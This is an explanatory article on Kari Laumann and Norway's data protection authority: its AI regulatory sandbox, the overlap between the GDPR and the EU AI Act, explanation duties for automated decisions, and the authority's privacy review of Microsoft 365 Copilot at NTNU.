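# Kari Laumann on generative AI, transparency and the EU AI Act in Norway

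## Who is Kari Laumann, and which rules does she speak about?

Kari Laumann is a social scientist who has led technology and analysis work at Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority. In 2020 she led the work to build its regulatory sandbox for artificial intelligence (AI), a scheme in which officials work with selected organisations on real projects that are still in development. She speaks publicly about how companies and public bodies can develop AI within privacy law, and how a regulator can help them.

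Laumann's remarks relate to two European laws. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people whose data others use, and it has applied in Norway since 2018. The EU AI Act sets requirements for AI systems according to their risk, and in August 2026 Norway was still preparing the national law that will give it effect. Nearly all of her remarks on record date from 2020 to 2022, when the AI Act was at most a proposal and ChatGPT was new or did not yet exist. There are few of them, but they can now be compared with several years of later events.

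### Career and posts

Laumann worked in technology policy before moving to data protection. From 2006 to 2013 she was a senior project manager at the Norwegian Board of Technology (Teknologirådet), according to W@'s *Kari Laumann*, an undated professional profile. In its annual report for 2013, the Board described itself as an independent public body that advises parliament and the government on new technology. Laumann advised parliament on how a technology might affect society and where it might lead.

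She also spent two years in Bangkok as a vice-president at Telenor, the Norwegian telecoms group, responsible for privacy in its Asian business units. The profile doesn't list the years. If the posting followed her time at the Board, it fell between 2013 and 2018, the year Datatilsynet published a report on AI and privacy that she had led. She had therefore worked on privacy both in a large company and in the public sector before she began advising companies on it.

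The sandbox was her next large assignment. Another undated profile, the OECD's *Kari Laumann*, credits her with leading its development in 2020. The idea came from the government, which had included a privacy sandbox in its national AI strategy. Markussen (2023) dates the launch to autumn 2020 in *Evaluering av Datatilsynets sandkasse for kunstig intelligens*, an evaluation the authority commissioned.

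Sources give her different job titles. In May 2021, Tech Brew's *To regulate AI, try playing in a sandbox* (2021) described her simply as the person who ran the sandbox project. The Privacy Symposium, a data protection conference, listed her as head of the "Technology and Analysis Division" on its April 2022 speaker page, *Ms. Kari Laumann*, and kept "Technology and Analysis" on its pages of the same name for April 2023 and June 2024. In December 2022, *How to play in the AI sandbox* (2022), from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), introduced her as head of the section for research, analysis and policy and as project manager for the sandbox. The OECD profile lists her as acting head of department for research, analysis and politics.

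The Norwegian word *politikk* means both "policy" and "politics", so the IAPP and OECD titles probably refer to the same field of work, at different ranks. The symposium titles from 2023 and 2024 are weaker evidence than their dates suggest, because the biography beneath them repeats the 2022 text word for word, and the organisers may just have reused it. Her colleague Eirik Gulbrandsen made the slides *KI, samfunnssikkerhet og personvern* while EU lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act. In them he gave his own unit as the section for technology, security and inspection, so technology had its own section by then. A larger division could still have sat above both sections.

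Laumann's role in late 2026 is unconfirmed. In August 2026, Norway's digitalisation ministry reported to parliament that the authority's leadership group has since September 2024 included one head for research, analysis and policy and another for technology, security and inspection (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, *Datatilsynets og Personvernnemndas årsrapportar for 2025*, 2026). The ministry did not name the people in these posts. The first post matches the title Laumann held in December 2022, but her latest dated title is from June 2024, and it would be a guess to say she still holds it.

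### What Datatilsynet does

Datatilsynet is an independent administrative body. Under section 20 of Norway's Personal Data Act, the ministry cannot instruct it in individual cases or in its professional work more generally. The ministry does control its funding and assigns it tasks in a yearly letter. In 2025 the authority had about NOK 91 million to spend, including NOK 6 million for the sandbox. At the end of that year it employed 65 people, twelve of them students in quarter-time posts.

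In 2025, Parliament wanted to know how social media platforms store biometric data about Norwegian consumers, and the ministry asked the authority to use its legal powers to get the information from six platforms. According to Datatilsynet's *Årsrapport for 2025*, the authority replied that it had no power to collect information on the ministry's behalf, and instead set out what it already knew. Likewise, a government can request and fund a sandbox like Laumann's, but it cannot decide what advice the officials give there.

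The authority's softest tool is guidance, and it counts the sandbox as part of this. Its advice service took 5,289 enquiries in 2025. Inspections are a harder tool. The authority carried out 55 that year, 50 of them by letter in a single campaign on how municipalities vet digital tools for schools. More recently, it wrote to three hotel chains after repeated fraud attempts against their guests. Digi.no's *Personopplysninger på avveie* describes a written phase, with visits to selected hotels to follow.

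When officials find a breach, they can reprimand the organisation, order it to change its practices, or fine it. In 2026 the authority reprimanded the gym chain Sats, which had required a photograph of every member. Digi.no's *Datatilsynet irettesetter Sats for bildekrav* (2026) reports that the authority found three breaches of the GDPR and ordered a series of changes. One complaint against Sats was that it had told members too little about its grounds for collecting the photographs and about how to object.

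Fines can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of annual turnover, as NHO (2024), the Confederation of Norwegian Enterprise, explained in training slides. NHO used the dating app Grindr as a cautionary example. Grindr was fined NOK 65 million for passing on its users' personal data, and an appeal court ruled against the company in October 2025. In *Datatilsynet gir rekordbot til adtech-aktør*, the lawyers Rikardsen and Søndersrød (2026) reported a record fine against an advertising-technology company.

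Such cases are rare, though. By the ministry's count, the authority imposed two fines in 2025, down from five the year before. It issued reprimands in 19 cases and orders in 16, and in another 132 decisions it found a breach but imposed nothing. A company is far more likely to deal with a Datatilsynet adviser or caseworker than to be fined. *Både vaktbikkje og førerhund?* (2024), an evaluation from DFØ, the government's agency for public management, refers to the authority's double role of enforcing and advising in its title, which means "Both watchdog and guide dog?" Laumann's sandbox is part of the advisory work, but the authority keeps its enforcement powers.

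### Two laws and one chatbot

The GDPR protects individuals by regulating how organisations process their personal data. Personal data are any information or assessment that can be linked to an individual, and "processing" covers practically anything an organisation does with them, including collecting, storing, analysing, combining, passing on and deleting them. An organisation may process personal data only if it has a legal basis, which is one of the grounds in the regulation, such as consent or a legitimate interest. It must also be transparent by telling people that it uses their data, which data it uses, and for what purpose.

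The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI systems by sorting their uses into four levels of risk. It bans a few practices at the top level. High-risk uses come next and carry the heaviest duties. Below them are uses where the main requirement is openness towards the people affected. The Act leaves all other uses mostly unregulated. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models on which companies build many different products.

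Gulbrandsen compared the high-risk uses in the draft law with projects that had already been through the sandbox and found considerable overlap. Secure Practice, a firm that tailors security training to individual employees, fell under working life, the welfare agency NAV under access to public benefits, and Finterai under credit assessment. Officials had worked with all three as privacy cases, and the overlap explains why people who ran a privacy sandbox were soon talking about the AI Act. The comparison was one engineer's reading of an unfinished text, so it does not settle how a regulator would classify the systems today.

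Neither law applies in Norway automatically when the EU passes it. Norway is outside the EU but takes over much EU law as a member of the European Economic Area (EEA). For a regulation of this kind, the EEA partners first agree to add it to the EEA Agreement, and Norway then gives it effect through its own statute. For the GDPR, that statute is the Personal Data Act of 2018 (Kommunal- og moderniseringsdepartementet, *Datatilsynets og Personvernnemndas årsrapporter for 2019*, 2020). Under this arrangement, Datatilsynet sits on the European Data Protection Board, where national authorities agree on how to read the GDPR, but has no vote there, although it joined about 150 of the Board's meetings in 2025.

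Norway has not finished the second step for the AI Act. In *Tildelingsbrev Datatilsynet 2025* (2025), a supplement to its yearly letter to Datatilsynet, the ministry planned to put a bill before parliament in the spring of 2026 and chose the Norwegian Communications Authority (Nkom) to coordinate supervision. In August 2026 the ministry still referred to "the coming AI law". That summer, Line Coll, Datatilsynet's director since August 2022, complained that shops were already selling AI glasses while Norway had not yet introduced the rules meant to govern their use of face recognition, according to Digi.no's *Datatilsynet*.

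The two laws overlap most visibly in generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code. ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot are familiar examples. Developers train the models behind such products on huge quantities of text from the internet, and Teknologirådet's *Generative AI brings new data privacy challenges* notes that this text can include personal data, for instance from social media and blogs. Personal data can also enter later. Datatilsynet's *Personvern og generativ KI*, a 2024 slide deck with no named speaker, describes privacy problems at three stages: when a model is built, when an organisation adapts it and when it is in everyday use. For example, a chatbot in use may guess at private facts about a person.

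If an employer lets a chatbot read job applications and rank the candidates, the GDPR requires the employer to have a legal basis for using the applicants' data and to tell them about it. The employer will probably also need a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), the written risk analysis that the GDPR requires before high-risk processing. The AI Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use, so it gives both the system's supplier and the employer further duties on matters such as testing, documentation and human oversight. Satisfying one law does not satisfy the other. In Schultz's *Hva betyr den nye KI-loven for deg?*, a lawyer at the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency placed the AI Act alongside the GDPR and other existing law, including the rules on discrimination and copyright.

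The GDPR and the AI Act overlap only partly. An ordinary customer list falls under the GDPR but not the AI Act. A chatbot that answers questions about train times may hold hardly any personal data, but under the AI Act its users should still be told that they are dealing with a machine.

In practice, Norway therefore already has a regulator for chatbots, whatever happens to the AI bill. The privacy group noyb complained to Datatilsynet after a user typed his own name into ChatGPT and it produced false claims that he had committed crimes. The complaint, covered in PC Gamer's *ChatGPT faces legal complaint after a user inputted their own name*, rests on the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate, so noyb could file it without an AI law.

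### The public record

The earliest talk by Laumann found so far is from 25 November 2020, when she presented the planned sandbox at a forum of the Digitalisation Agency. Her signed slides are titled *Hvorfor en sandkasse om personvern og KI?* ("Why a sandbox on privacy and AI?") (Laumann, 2020). Her interview with Tech Brew followed on 26 May 2021. On 6 April 2022 she took part in a Privacy Symposium session on innovative technologies. In December 2022 she joined an online IAPP panel with a European Commission official and the head of Secure Practice. LaCasse's *Are EU AI Act sandboxes viable without GDPR waivers for experimentation?* gives the fullest account of what she said there. It dates the panel to 12 December, while the IAPP's own page is dated 8 December. She took part in two more symposium sessions, on fundamental rights on 20 April 2023 and on compliance sandboxes on 12 June 2024.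 Only the programme entries are available for the three symposium sessions, and they list her without describing her views. Elsewhere, colleagues often spoke instead. Arild Opheim made the sandbox podcast episode announced in SLATE's *Podcast on AVT in Datatilsynets Regulatory Sandbox for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and Coll spoke for the authority at the ministry's seminar on the responsible use of generative AI, *Ansvarlig bruk av generativ KI* (2024). None of Laumann's quoted remarks deals with generative AI.

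Laumann's own words are the remarks that Tech Brew and LaCasse attribute to her by name, plus her signed 2020 slides. Annual reports, strategies, guidance and unsigned slides give Datatilsynet's position, and Coll's statements are attributed to Coll. The list of sandbox aims in Laumann's slides is better read as the authority's common line, because Gulbrandsen later showed the same list in the same words.

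## What does she say a regulatory sandbox can and cannot do?

Laumann bases her case for the sandbox on a complaint she heard from organisations that wanted to use AI. They had the GDPR and some general guidance, but could not tell what the rules meant for the system they were building. In May 2021 she told Tech Brew that "people are asking for examples" and that the sandbox could provide them. She gave the IAPP panel a similar account in December 2022. LaCasse reports her saying that businesses and academics had told the authority they could work within the GDPR but did not fully understand how to comply in practice.

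She gave her most specific account in October 2023, speaking by video link from Oslo to the UN's Internet Governance Forum. According to the uncorrected live captions in IGF's *Sandboxes for Data Governance* (2023), she said companies had asked her authority whether transparency meant opening the "black box" of an algorithm, what a fair algorithm looks like, and how a developer can keep personal data to a minimum when AI needs so much of it. She added that Europe had few legal precedents for answering these questions.

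In her 2020 slides, Laumann thanks about fifty bodies for their input to the consultation, including the bank DNB, several trade unions, three police bodies and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection authority. The ICO already had its own sandbox, and Laumann told the forum that the ICO had shared its experience and documents.

### Advice and little else

At the IAPP panel, Laumann said that participants do not get money, infrastructure, an exemption from the rules or a stamp of approval. "We basically give advice," she said. The word "sandbox" suggests more than advice. Her own slides had defined a regulatory sandbox as a controlled test environment for experiments with new products, and in finance, where the idea began, regulators have let firms try products on a limited number of customers. Datatilsynet has no test platform. Some people interviewed for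 the 2023 evaluation told Markussen that the name probably does not convey what the scheme does.

In 2023 Laumann said that the GDPR allows a data protection authority to handle cases, enforce the rules and give guidance, and that the sandbox is "dialogue-based guidance". It does not produce a decision, the regulations still apply, and the company chooses what to do with the advice. LaCasse's 2022 paraphrase, that the authority would grant no waivers "for now", makes the refusal sound like a policy that could change. Laumann's later explanation suggests that the limit is legal, as does the sandbox's written framework, under which the authority cannot grant dispensations.

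According to Markussen, however, the framework also states that Datatilsynet does not intend to take corrective measures while an organisation is in the sandbox. Participants therefore run less risk than Laumann's list implies, although the statement is not a promise and applies only during the project.

The sandbox advises only a handful of organisations, so Laumann told the panel that it aims to "help many by helping one". Officials pick cases that raise questions other organisations share, and they publish an exit report on each. She named four selection criteria: the project must be based on AI, it must address a specific privacy question, the applicant must be a Norwegian-based company, and the work must serve a purpose in society beyond the developer's own goals.

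The framework requires only that an applicant fall under Datatilsynet's supervision, so LaCasse's word "company" is too narrow. Public bodies submitted about a third of the applications in the first four rounds. An internal committee talks to every applicant. An outside group, with members from bodies such as Innovation Norway and the Equality and Anti-Discrimination Ombud, helps judge the benefit to society, and Datatilsynet's management makes the final choice.

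### Secure Practice, step by step

Secure Practice entered the sandbox with the first group in March 2021. The firm wanted to profile a client's employees by the security risk they pose, so that it could tailor its training. Such profiles could reveal a lot about individual workers to their employer. In slides published by the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency, Digdir, Laumann's colleague Gulbrandsen notes that the use of machine learning, a new technology, called for a DPIA. Gulbrandsen also lists the rules relevant to the legal basis: the Working Environment Act, the Norwegian regulation on employers' access to e-mail, and the GDPR's provision on legitimate interests.

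Each participant first agrees a plan with the authority. For Secure Practice, Tech Brew describes four workshops:

1. The first dealt with which data clients may collect about their employees.
2. The second examined the firm's role as a data processor, meaning a company that handles personal data on a client's behalf. The client, as controller, decides what the data are for and carries the main responsibility.
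3. In the third, the firm and the officials worked on the DPIA.
4. The fourth was about transparency, and how to explain the collected data to clients and to their employees.

A Datatilsynet lawyer dedicated to the project helped Secure Practice prepare between workshops, for instance by gathering material for the DPIA. The firm also joined the other participants in two shared workshops, on anonymisation and on machine learning. Meanwhile, its engineers built a simpler version of the product that did not profile anyone. Erlend Andreas Gjære, the chief executive, hoped this would let the firm launch a compliant service soon after its time in the sandbox ended in September.

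The exit report took longer. Datatilsynet announced it in Norwegian at the start of February 2022, and its English list, *Reports from the sandbox projects*, dates it 8 March. Several other participants told Markussen that the authority also took a long time to approve their finished reports, and its own staff agreed.

Gjære thought hard before applying to the sandbox. At the 2022 panel, he said of showing an unfinished system to a regulator, "You could get shut down." He applied because Datatilsynet had been approachable in recent years, which suggests that a sandbox depends partly on the reputation of the authority running it.

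### Places, projects and money

Demand far exceeded the number of places at first, and then it fell. Markussen gives these figures for the first four rounds:

| Application deadline | Applications | Private sector | Public sector | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 25 | 14 | 11 | 4 |
| September 2021 | 21 | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| March 2022 | 11 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| February 2023 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

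Datatilsynet attributed the decline to less advertising and, in 2022, to a more precise description of the projects it wanted. Many early applicants had mainly asked whether they had a legal basis for using their data, which was not the question the authority most wanted to explore. Markussen accepted that fewer but more relevant applications need not be a problem, but warned that six was almost too few for a varied selection. Officials interviewed the following year were less concerned and said they had no trouble finding enough good projects.

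*From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation* (Paul and Åm, 2025), a study by researchers at Norwegian universities, reports that the sandbox had run 16 projects by the end of 2024. In February 2026 Datatilsynet added four reports on data sharing. Most concern financial crime, and at least two came from a joint sandbox with Norway's Financial Supervisory Authority.

The budget was NOK 3 million in 2020, 9 million in 2021 and 9.2 million in 2022. Six ministries contributed from the second year. Laumann told Tech Brew that the 2021 money would pay for salaries, administration, marketing and communications. She also called funding a key to success and said two and a half years of guaranteed government money had opened doors.

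The evaluation partly supports her. Someone from another Norwegian sandbox told Markussen that departments can lose staff to such projects without getting full replacements. At Datatilsynet, the earmarked money broadly made up for the project managers the sandbox borrowed, although their ordinary tasks still suffered. In autumn 2022 the government proposed permanent funding, which began with the 2023 budget, and widened the scheme from AI to privacy-friendly digitalisation. But the NOK 6 million set aside for 2025 is about a third less than the 2022 budget, though the two figures may count different ministries' contributions.

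The evaluation did not cover cost-effectiveness, so it is unknown whether this is good value. Dividing the NOK 21.2 million for 2020 to 2022 by the ten projects completed by April 2023 gives roughly NOK 2 million per project. This figure is crude because the money also paid for setting up the scheme and for publicity.

### Do firms need an exemption?

LaCasse's article on the 2022 panel also quotes two critics of sandboxes that leave the rules in force. Alberto Di Felice of DigitalEurope, a technology trade association, said companies would need an incentive to take part, so the AI Act should waive GDPR liability for personal data used in experiments. Patrick Grady, an AI policy analyst, called the Act's sandbox provisions "a sandbag" that would add complexity for firms and give them little relief from existing rules. Both were criticizing an EU draft, not the Norwegian scheme, which had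 by then drawn 57 applications without offering any exemption.

The 2023 evaluation helps explain why organisations applied anyway. Consultants from Agenda Kaupang, led by Markussen, held 25 interviews or conversations: six with project participants, 13 with outside experts and other organisations, four with ministry representatives (three by e-mail) and two with Datatilsynet staff. They also studied project documents, with help from a technology academic and a law firm.

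Participants liked having a critical partner who asked why they had chosen one design over another. Several thought lawyers could have done part of the legal work, but Datatilsynet's assessments carried more weight. One said that building a product in a legal grey area would have been very risky without that clarification. Markussen concluded that participants could hardly have gained as much elsewhere.

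These are satisfied users of a free service, interviewed for an evaluation that its provider commissioned, so their praise should carry somewhat less weight. The evaluators also heard that large technology companies often avoid projects with personal data, and that some bigger organisations are wary of talking to the authority at all. Di Felice's argument is about firms like these, but the interviews cannot show whether an exemption would have persuaded them to take part.

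His objection is strongest where the law itself blocks a project, because advice can identify a legal gap but only new legislation or an exemption can close it. In one case, municipal and university partners wanted to analyse pupils' data from digital learning tools. According to Paul and Åm, officials spent two workshops on the legal basis, found it insufficient, and advised the partners to use a pending amendment of the Education Act to create a better one. The welfare agency NAV faced a similar obstacle.

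An exemption in the school project, though, would have let developers train a model on children's data without a proper legal basis. Paul and Åm defend Norway's refusal to grant exemptions as a crucial part of the sandbox's design. They add that it suits projects still being designed, before anyone tests a finished system on the public. The officials they interviewed doubted that regulators would learn as much from the EU's planned sandboxes if those came with exemptions. Under the AI Act, sandbox participants must still follow the law, but those who act in good faith are not fined.

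### Does the advice reach anyone else?

Rashida Richardson, an AI researcher at Rutgers Law School, raised a different problem in 2021, when she told Tech Brew that sandboxes do not scale. Even a rich country like Norway had taken on only four of 25 applicants. She still thought sandboxes were worth trying, and more likely to work in Europe, where regulators have money and legal powers, than in the United States.

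Laumann would reply that the published reports extend the sandbox's benefits beyond its participants. Her colleagues told Markussen that without effective outreach they would in practice be offering free consultancy. The sandbox newsletter grew from 115 recipients in August 2021 to 591 in March 2023, podcast episodes mostly drew between 600 and 900 listeners, and officials spoke at dozens of events.

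Several outside experts nevertheless believed that the material mainly reached *menigheten*, "the congregation", people who already followed the authority. One expert who worked on related subjects had not seen enough of the results. The clearest gaps in reach were at universities and large technology companies. Little more was known because Datatilsynet did little to measure who used its material.

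The reports also varied in usefulness. A technical reviewer found that some gave developers solid guidance while others only described the issues. A legal reviewer wanted references to earlier decisions and European regulators' guidance, which would have helped readers see how far a conclusion applied beyond the one project. The problem was partly that the sandbox teams had strong lawyers but limited technical expertise. In the most technically advanced projects, the participants brought that expertise themselves. Markussen recommended more technical staff, deeper reports and more publications that draw lessons from several projects, like the transparency report the authority had just issued.

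On this evidence, Richardson's criticism was still largely valid in 2023. Participants had clearly benefited, but the benefit to "many" was mostly still expected. The choice of projects may also favour some audiences over others. Private applicants outnumbered public ones by 41 to 22 in the first four rounds, yet Paul and Åm found that nine of the 16 projects up to 2024 dealt explicitly with public services or administration, and another four touched on them. Officials described this as unintended. Small firms often lack the staff and experience that make large public bodies' projects attractive.

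### Partner and watchdog

Laumann's account doesn't cover how the sandbox affects the authority itself. Paul and Åm studied this using annual reports, project plans, exit reports, seminar transcripts and interviews with three Datatilsynet officials, held between August and October 2024. They quote the officials anonymously, so nothing in the interviews can be credited to Laumann. The sample is small, and all three worked for the organisation under study, so their descriptions of problems are more persuasive than their enthusiasm.

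The officials said they used to keep their distance from people who sought guidance and tended to answer yes or no, but in the sandbox they looked for solutions with the participants. According to the earlier evaluation, some lawyers found this hard because they did not want to give advice unless they were completely sure.

Paul and Åm see a conflict of roles. One official who had worked on the NAV project said that when the law hindered innovation, the team would raise the matter, for example by pressing the ministry for a change. But these legal obstacles come from the data protection rules that the authority enforces. Paul and Åm also worry that officials who grow used to cooperation may lose some critical distance, or tone down their concerns in public to preserve trust.

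They found no case in which this had happened, and officials sometimes gave blunt advice. When the Norwegian Police University College wanted to build PrevBOT, a tool for detecting the grooming of children online, officials openly said that it had no legal basis for using live chatroom data to train the model. The selection of projects is harder to check. Officials told the researchers that they reject clearly illegal projects and those without enough public value, but they would not give details of those they had rejected.

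Laumann told the IGF session that the sandbox was "quite resource-intensive" because her team goes deep into every case. In 2023 the authority had 68 staff to handle more than 4,200 new cases and 119 inspections. One official said that time spent on the sandbox sometimes came at the expense of enforcement that the authority ought to have pursued.

The officials were most frustrated by what happens after a project ends. "When we're finished with a project, we're finished with the project," one told Paul and Åm. The NAV report had recommended a clearer legal mandate, and the officials were surprised that nothing seemed to have come of it, given NAV's size and influence. Another interviewee thought the authority was fairly unlikely to take enforcement action against a former participant, because it has so few resources for inspections. Participants remain fully bound by the GDPR, as Laumann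 says, but the authority seldom checks whether they followed its advice. Other organisations can learn from her examples how a system might comply with the law, but they can seldom find out whether the finished system did.

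## How do the GDPR and its transparency duties apply to generative AI?

Laumann has made no known public statement on ChatGPT, Copilot or any other generative AI, but her colleagues have spoken on the subject. Tobias Judin discussed it with Computer Weekly in 2023, and a conference programme entry, V2 Security's *Norwegian Data Protection Authority*, lists Gulbrandsen as the speaker on Copilot. Laumann's closest remark was about AI in general. In October 2023, she relayed a question from companies about whether transparency means opening an algorithm's "black box". The authority had given a general answer five years earlier, in the report on AI and privacy that she led.

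### What counts as an explanation

A black box is a model whose output people can see but whose workings they cannot follow. In its 2018 report, the Norwegian Data Protection Authority concluded that a right to an explanation does not always require revealing how such a model works internally. However, the explanation must let a person understand why a decision was made or what would have to change for a different result. For instance, a bank could tell a rejected applicant that a smaller debt would have led to approval, without revealing its code.

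Under Article 13 of the GDPR, organisations must inform people when they collect personal data from them. Article 14 covers data obtained from other sources, and Article 15 lets people ask what data an organisation holds about them. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. For those decisions, Articles 13 to 15 also require meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. An organisation that uses AI on personal data must therefore almost always be open about the processing, but its duty to explain a particular result is strongest where no human has a real part in the decision.

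The EU Court of Justice has since strengthened the duty to explain. Cutter's *Explain Yourself* recounts that the Court found a credit score can be a decision under Article 22 if a third party, such as a bank, draws strongly on it. In February 2025, the Court ruled in case C-203/22, in which a mobile operator had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The credit agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result could be. This is close to the 2018 report's position. If the agency invoked trade secrets, it had to show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which would weigh both sides' interests.

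The sandbox project with NAV, the welfare agency, shows what an explanation might involve. NAV wanted to predict how long a person's sick leave would last, so that its advisers could judge who needed a follow-up meeting. An adviser would still make the decision, so Article 22 would not normally apply, but the project's exit report has a section on how to explain the use of AI. In his slides, Gulbrandsen names five audiences for such explanations: citizens, caseworkers, developers, the organisation itself, and society and its authorities.

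A person on sick leave needs to know that NAV makes a prediction, which data it uses, and what it may lead to. The adviser needs to see what pushed this particular prediction up or down, because otherwise there is little basis for overruling it. An adviser who simply accepts every prediction may also bring the case back under the ban in Article 22. Datatilsynet later made the same point about Copilot, writing that the ban can apply when a decision-maker in practice relies blindly on the tool.

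Gulbrandsen's slides include LIME, a technique for explaining single predictions. It varies the input slightly many times and records how the prediction changes, to estimate which factors mattered most in that case. This suits a model like NAV's, which turns a known set of facts into one prediction. It is harder to apply to a chatbot, because the answer may be hundreds of words long and draw on text that nobody selected in advance.

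NAV had a larger problem that better explanations would not have solved. It had a legal basis for using a machine-learning model but none for training one, which Gulbrandsen calls a "Catch-22".

### Personal data from training to output

In January 2024, YouGov surveyed 1,009 Norwegian adults for Datatilsynet and Teknologirådet. According to Datatilsynet's 2024 slides, 59 per cent said they were worried about how AI uses their personal data, and 11 per cent disagreed. They were less sure about the benefits, with 28 per cent saying a digital AI assistant could make them more effective and creative at work and 31 per cent disagreeing. The question about data was broad, so it is unclear whether people feared leaks, false output or the use of their data to train AI.

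The slides pair the problems at each stage with remedies:

| Stage | Privacy problem | Suggested remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Building the base model | Developers scrape data from the internet | Train on "lawful" datasets; remove identifying details |
| Adapting it | The model may reveal personal data | Remove identifying details; check the terms; store data locally |
| Using it | The model generates new data and guesses private facts; information, correction and erasure become difficult | Technical and organisational control of data; good information; knowledge among users |

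At the first stage, the developer needs a legal basis for collecting the data. Computer Weekly notes that developers usually train on material without the knowledge or consent of the people it came from. According to Teknologirådet, Google and OpenAI respond that they use publicly available data, and OpenAI adds that large language models need huge amounts of text to be useful. But the GDPR has no general exception for public data. A developer can claim a legitimate interest, but must then show that the data are necessary and that people's rights do not outweigh that interest. Whether such collection is lawful was still an open question, and the authority's slides put "lawful" in quotation marks.

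Informing people is hard at this stage because the developer has no contact with most of them. Article 14 allows an exception where individual notice would take a disproportionate effort, but the developer must still make the information public. Some companies may not even know enough to give a full account. Gulbrandsen quotes an internal Facebook document whose writers admitted they lacked "an adequate level of control and explainability" over how their systems used data. Datatilsynet's 2024 annual report covers its guidance to the public that year on how to opt out of technology companies' use of their data, though opting out mainly helps those who hear about it in time.

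A regulator can act against a developer at this stage. Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT and later found that OpenAI had violated the GDPR, according to the scholarly chapter *Generative AI and Data Protection*.

Regulators have disagreed about whether a trained model still contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model as such does not, because it stores numerical relationships between fragments of text. That December, the European Data Protection Board took the more cautious view that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract those data from it, and that regulators must assess this case by case. Poul Schmith's *Notat vedrørende AI-modellers anonymitet og statslige dataanvarliges databeskyttelsesretlige forpligtelser* (2025), a legal memo on the Danish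 state's use of Copilot, covers both positions. If Hamburg is right, a person who wants data erased can demand changes to the training set or the output, but has no GDPR claim against the model itself.

An organisation can adapt a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, such as health records or legal documents. Teknologirådet warns that the model can memorise parts of this data and reproduce them for users who should not have access. The GDPR's data minimisation rule, under which an organisation may use only the data it needs for its purpose, is therefore a reason to remove names and other identifying details before training starts.

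Personal data also enters generative AI systems through everyday use, when employees type it into their questions. Datatilsynet advises distinguishing private accounts from business accounts, checking whether the supplier trains on what users enter, opting out where possible, and setting rules for prompts. A model can also infer things that a user never meant to disclose. Teknologirådet describes research from Zurich in which language models inferred personal facts from ordinary text. For example, someone who mentions missing the morning tram probably lives in a city with trams.

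The GDPR requires an organisation to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data without delay. This is harder in a language model than in a customer database, because the model has no entry that a clerk can find and change. Microsoft has compared removing data from a model to taking an ingredient out of a baked cake. According to Teknologirådet, the company had managed to make a model "unlearn" information about Harry Potter, but the field remained very immature. In the meantime, developers can block or filter particular false answers, which protects the person from the output but doesn't change the model.

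### Copilot at a university

The authority worked through these problems in most detail with NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, which has about 9,000 employees and 43,000 students. In the spring of 2024 NTNU tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. When an employee makes a request, Copilot searches the e-mails, documents, calendars, meetings and chats that the employee can open. It adds what it finds to the request, and a language model then writes the answer. Microsoft says it does not train its language models on customers' data or prompts, so the main risk at NTNU was what Copilot could find.

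Copilot has the same access as its user, but it is far better at finding things. Suppose a student e-mails an adviser about an illness to explain a missed exam. Years later, the adviser may have forgotten the message, but Copilot can retrieve it in seconds and use it in an answer about something else. In 2024, customers could not switch off Copilot's access to a user's mailbox.

Datatilsynet's *Copilot med personvernbriller på* (2024), the exit report on the project, describes a case from the University of Oslo. Job applicants' CVs and the hiring committee's assessments had been open to every employee. The university argued that harm was less likely because staff would have had to search for the files or come across them by chance. Datatilsynet replied that this argument is weaker once an organisation uses Copilot, and that misplaced files of this kind are very common.

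NTNU tested Copilot on three tasks. In the first, an employee gathers material before writing a report. Doing this by hand may require no personal data, but Copilot can bring in e-mails and chats and so create a new use of personal data. In the second, Copilot writes the minutes of a meeting. Ordinary minutes record names and decisions, but Copilot also needs a recording and a transcript, which capture people's voices and manner of speaking. The third task is handling cases by e-mail. Datatilsynet narrowed it to checking whether an application for a master's programme was complete, so that it could analyse a specific purpose.

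NTNU wrote a single DPIA for Copilot as a whole and gave legitimate interest as the legal basis. Datatilsynet rejected both choices. It wrote that Copilot is a means of processing data and that "Copilot in operation" is not a purpose, so the document did not meet the GDPR's requirements for a DPIA. NTNU would have to describe each task, or each group of similar tasks, and compare the processing before and after Copilot. It could not rely on legitimate interest for its work as a public authority. Consent would seldom work either, because employees and students depend on the university and can consent only to the use of their own data.

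The authority's reading follows from the structure of the GDPR, in which the purpose determines what data an organisation may use, but this reading is very demanding. NTNU said it could not feasibly justify every item of data a user could access without a more thorough review, and in practice each user sets a new purpose with each prompt. Datatilsynet acknowledged that it had no definitive answer on how an organisation should keep those purposes compatible with the ones it first collected the data for. It suggested rules, training and precise prompts, although NTNU had already called it "utopian" to rely on instructing more than 70,000 users.

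On transparency, the authority advised NTNU to update its privacy notices to tell people whether it uses Copilot, for what purpose, on what legal basis, and roughly how the tool works. Where possible, NTNU should write directly to those affected. It should also label AI-generated content, especially when it includes personal data. But nobody could know exactly how Copilot selects the material it treats as relevant, partly because the model is a black box and Microsoft does not disclose the details. NTNU also doubted that it could always answer a request for access in full, since it could not identify every place where Copilot might have processed someone's data.

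Copilot also raised a transparency problem for employees, because it logs each user's prompts and its answers, and NTNU's administrators could search the log. Datatilsynet thought this probably counted as monitoring under the Norwegian regulation on employers' access to e-mail, which bans monitoring except to run the network or deal with security breaches. Quality control of the service might fall within the first exception. NTNU also found that a user could ask Copilot to assess a colleague's conduct and performance. Datatilsynet said this use would be unlikely to have a valid legal basis.

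Datatilsynet concluded that Norwegian organisations can use Copilot, "but not for everyone and not for everything". It said they should first put their files and access rights in order, then introduce Copilot in small steps for selected roles, and consider narrower tools that carry less risk. As a rule, they should not use it for tasks centred on people or their personal data. NTNU decided against a full rollout, partly because it judged its own information management not good enough.

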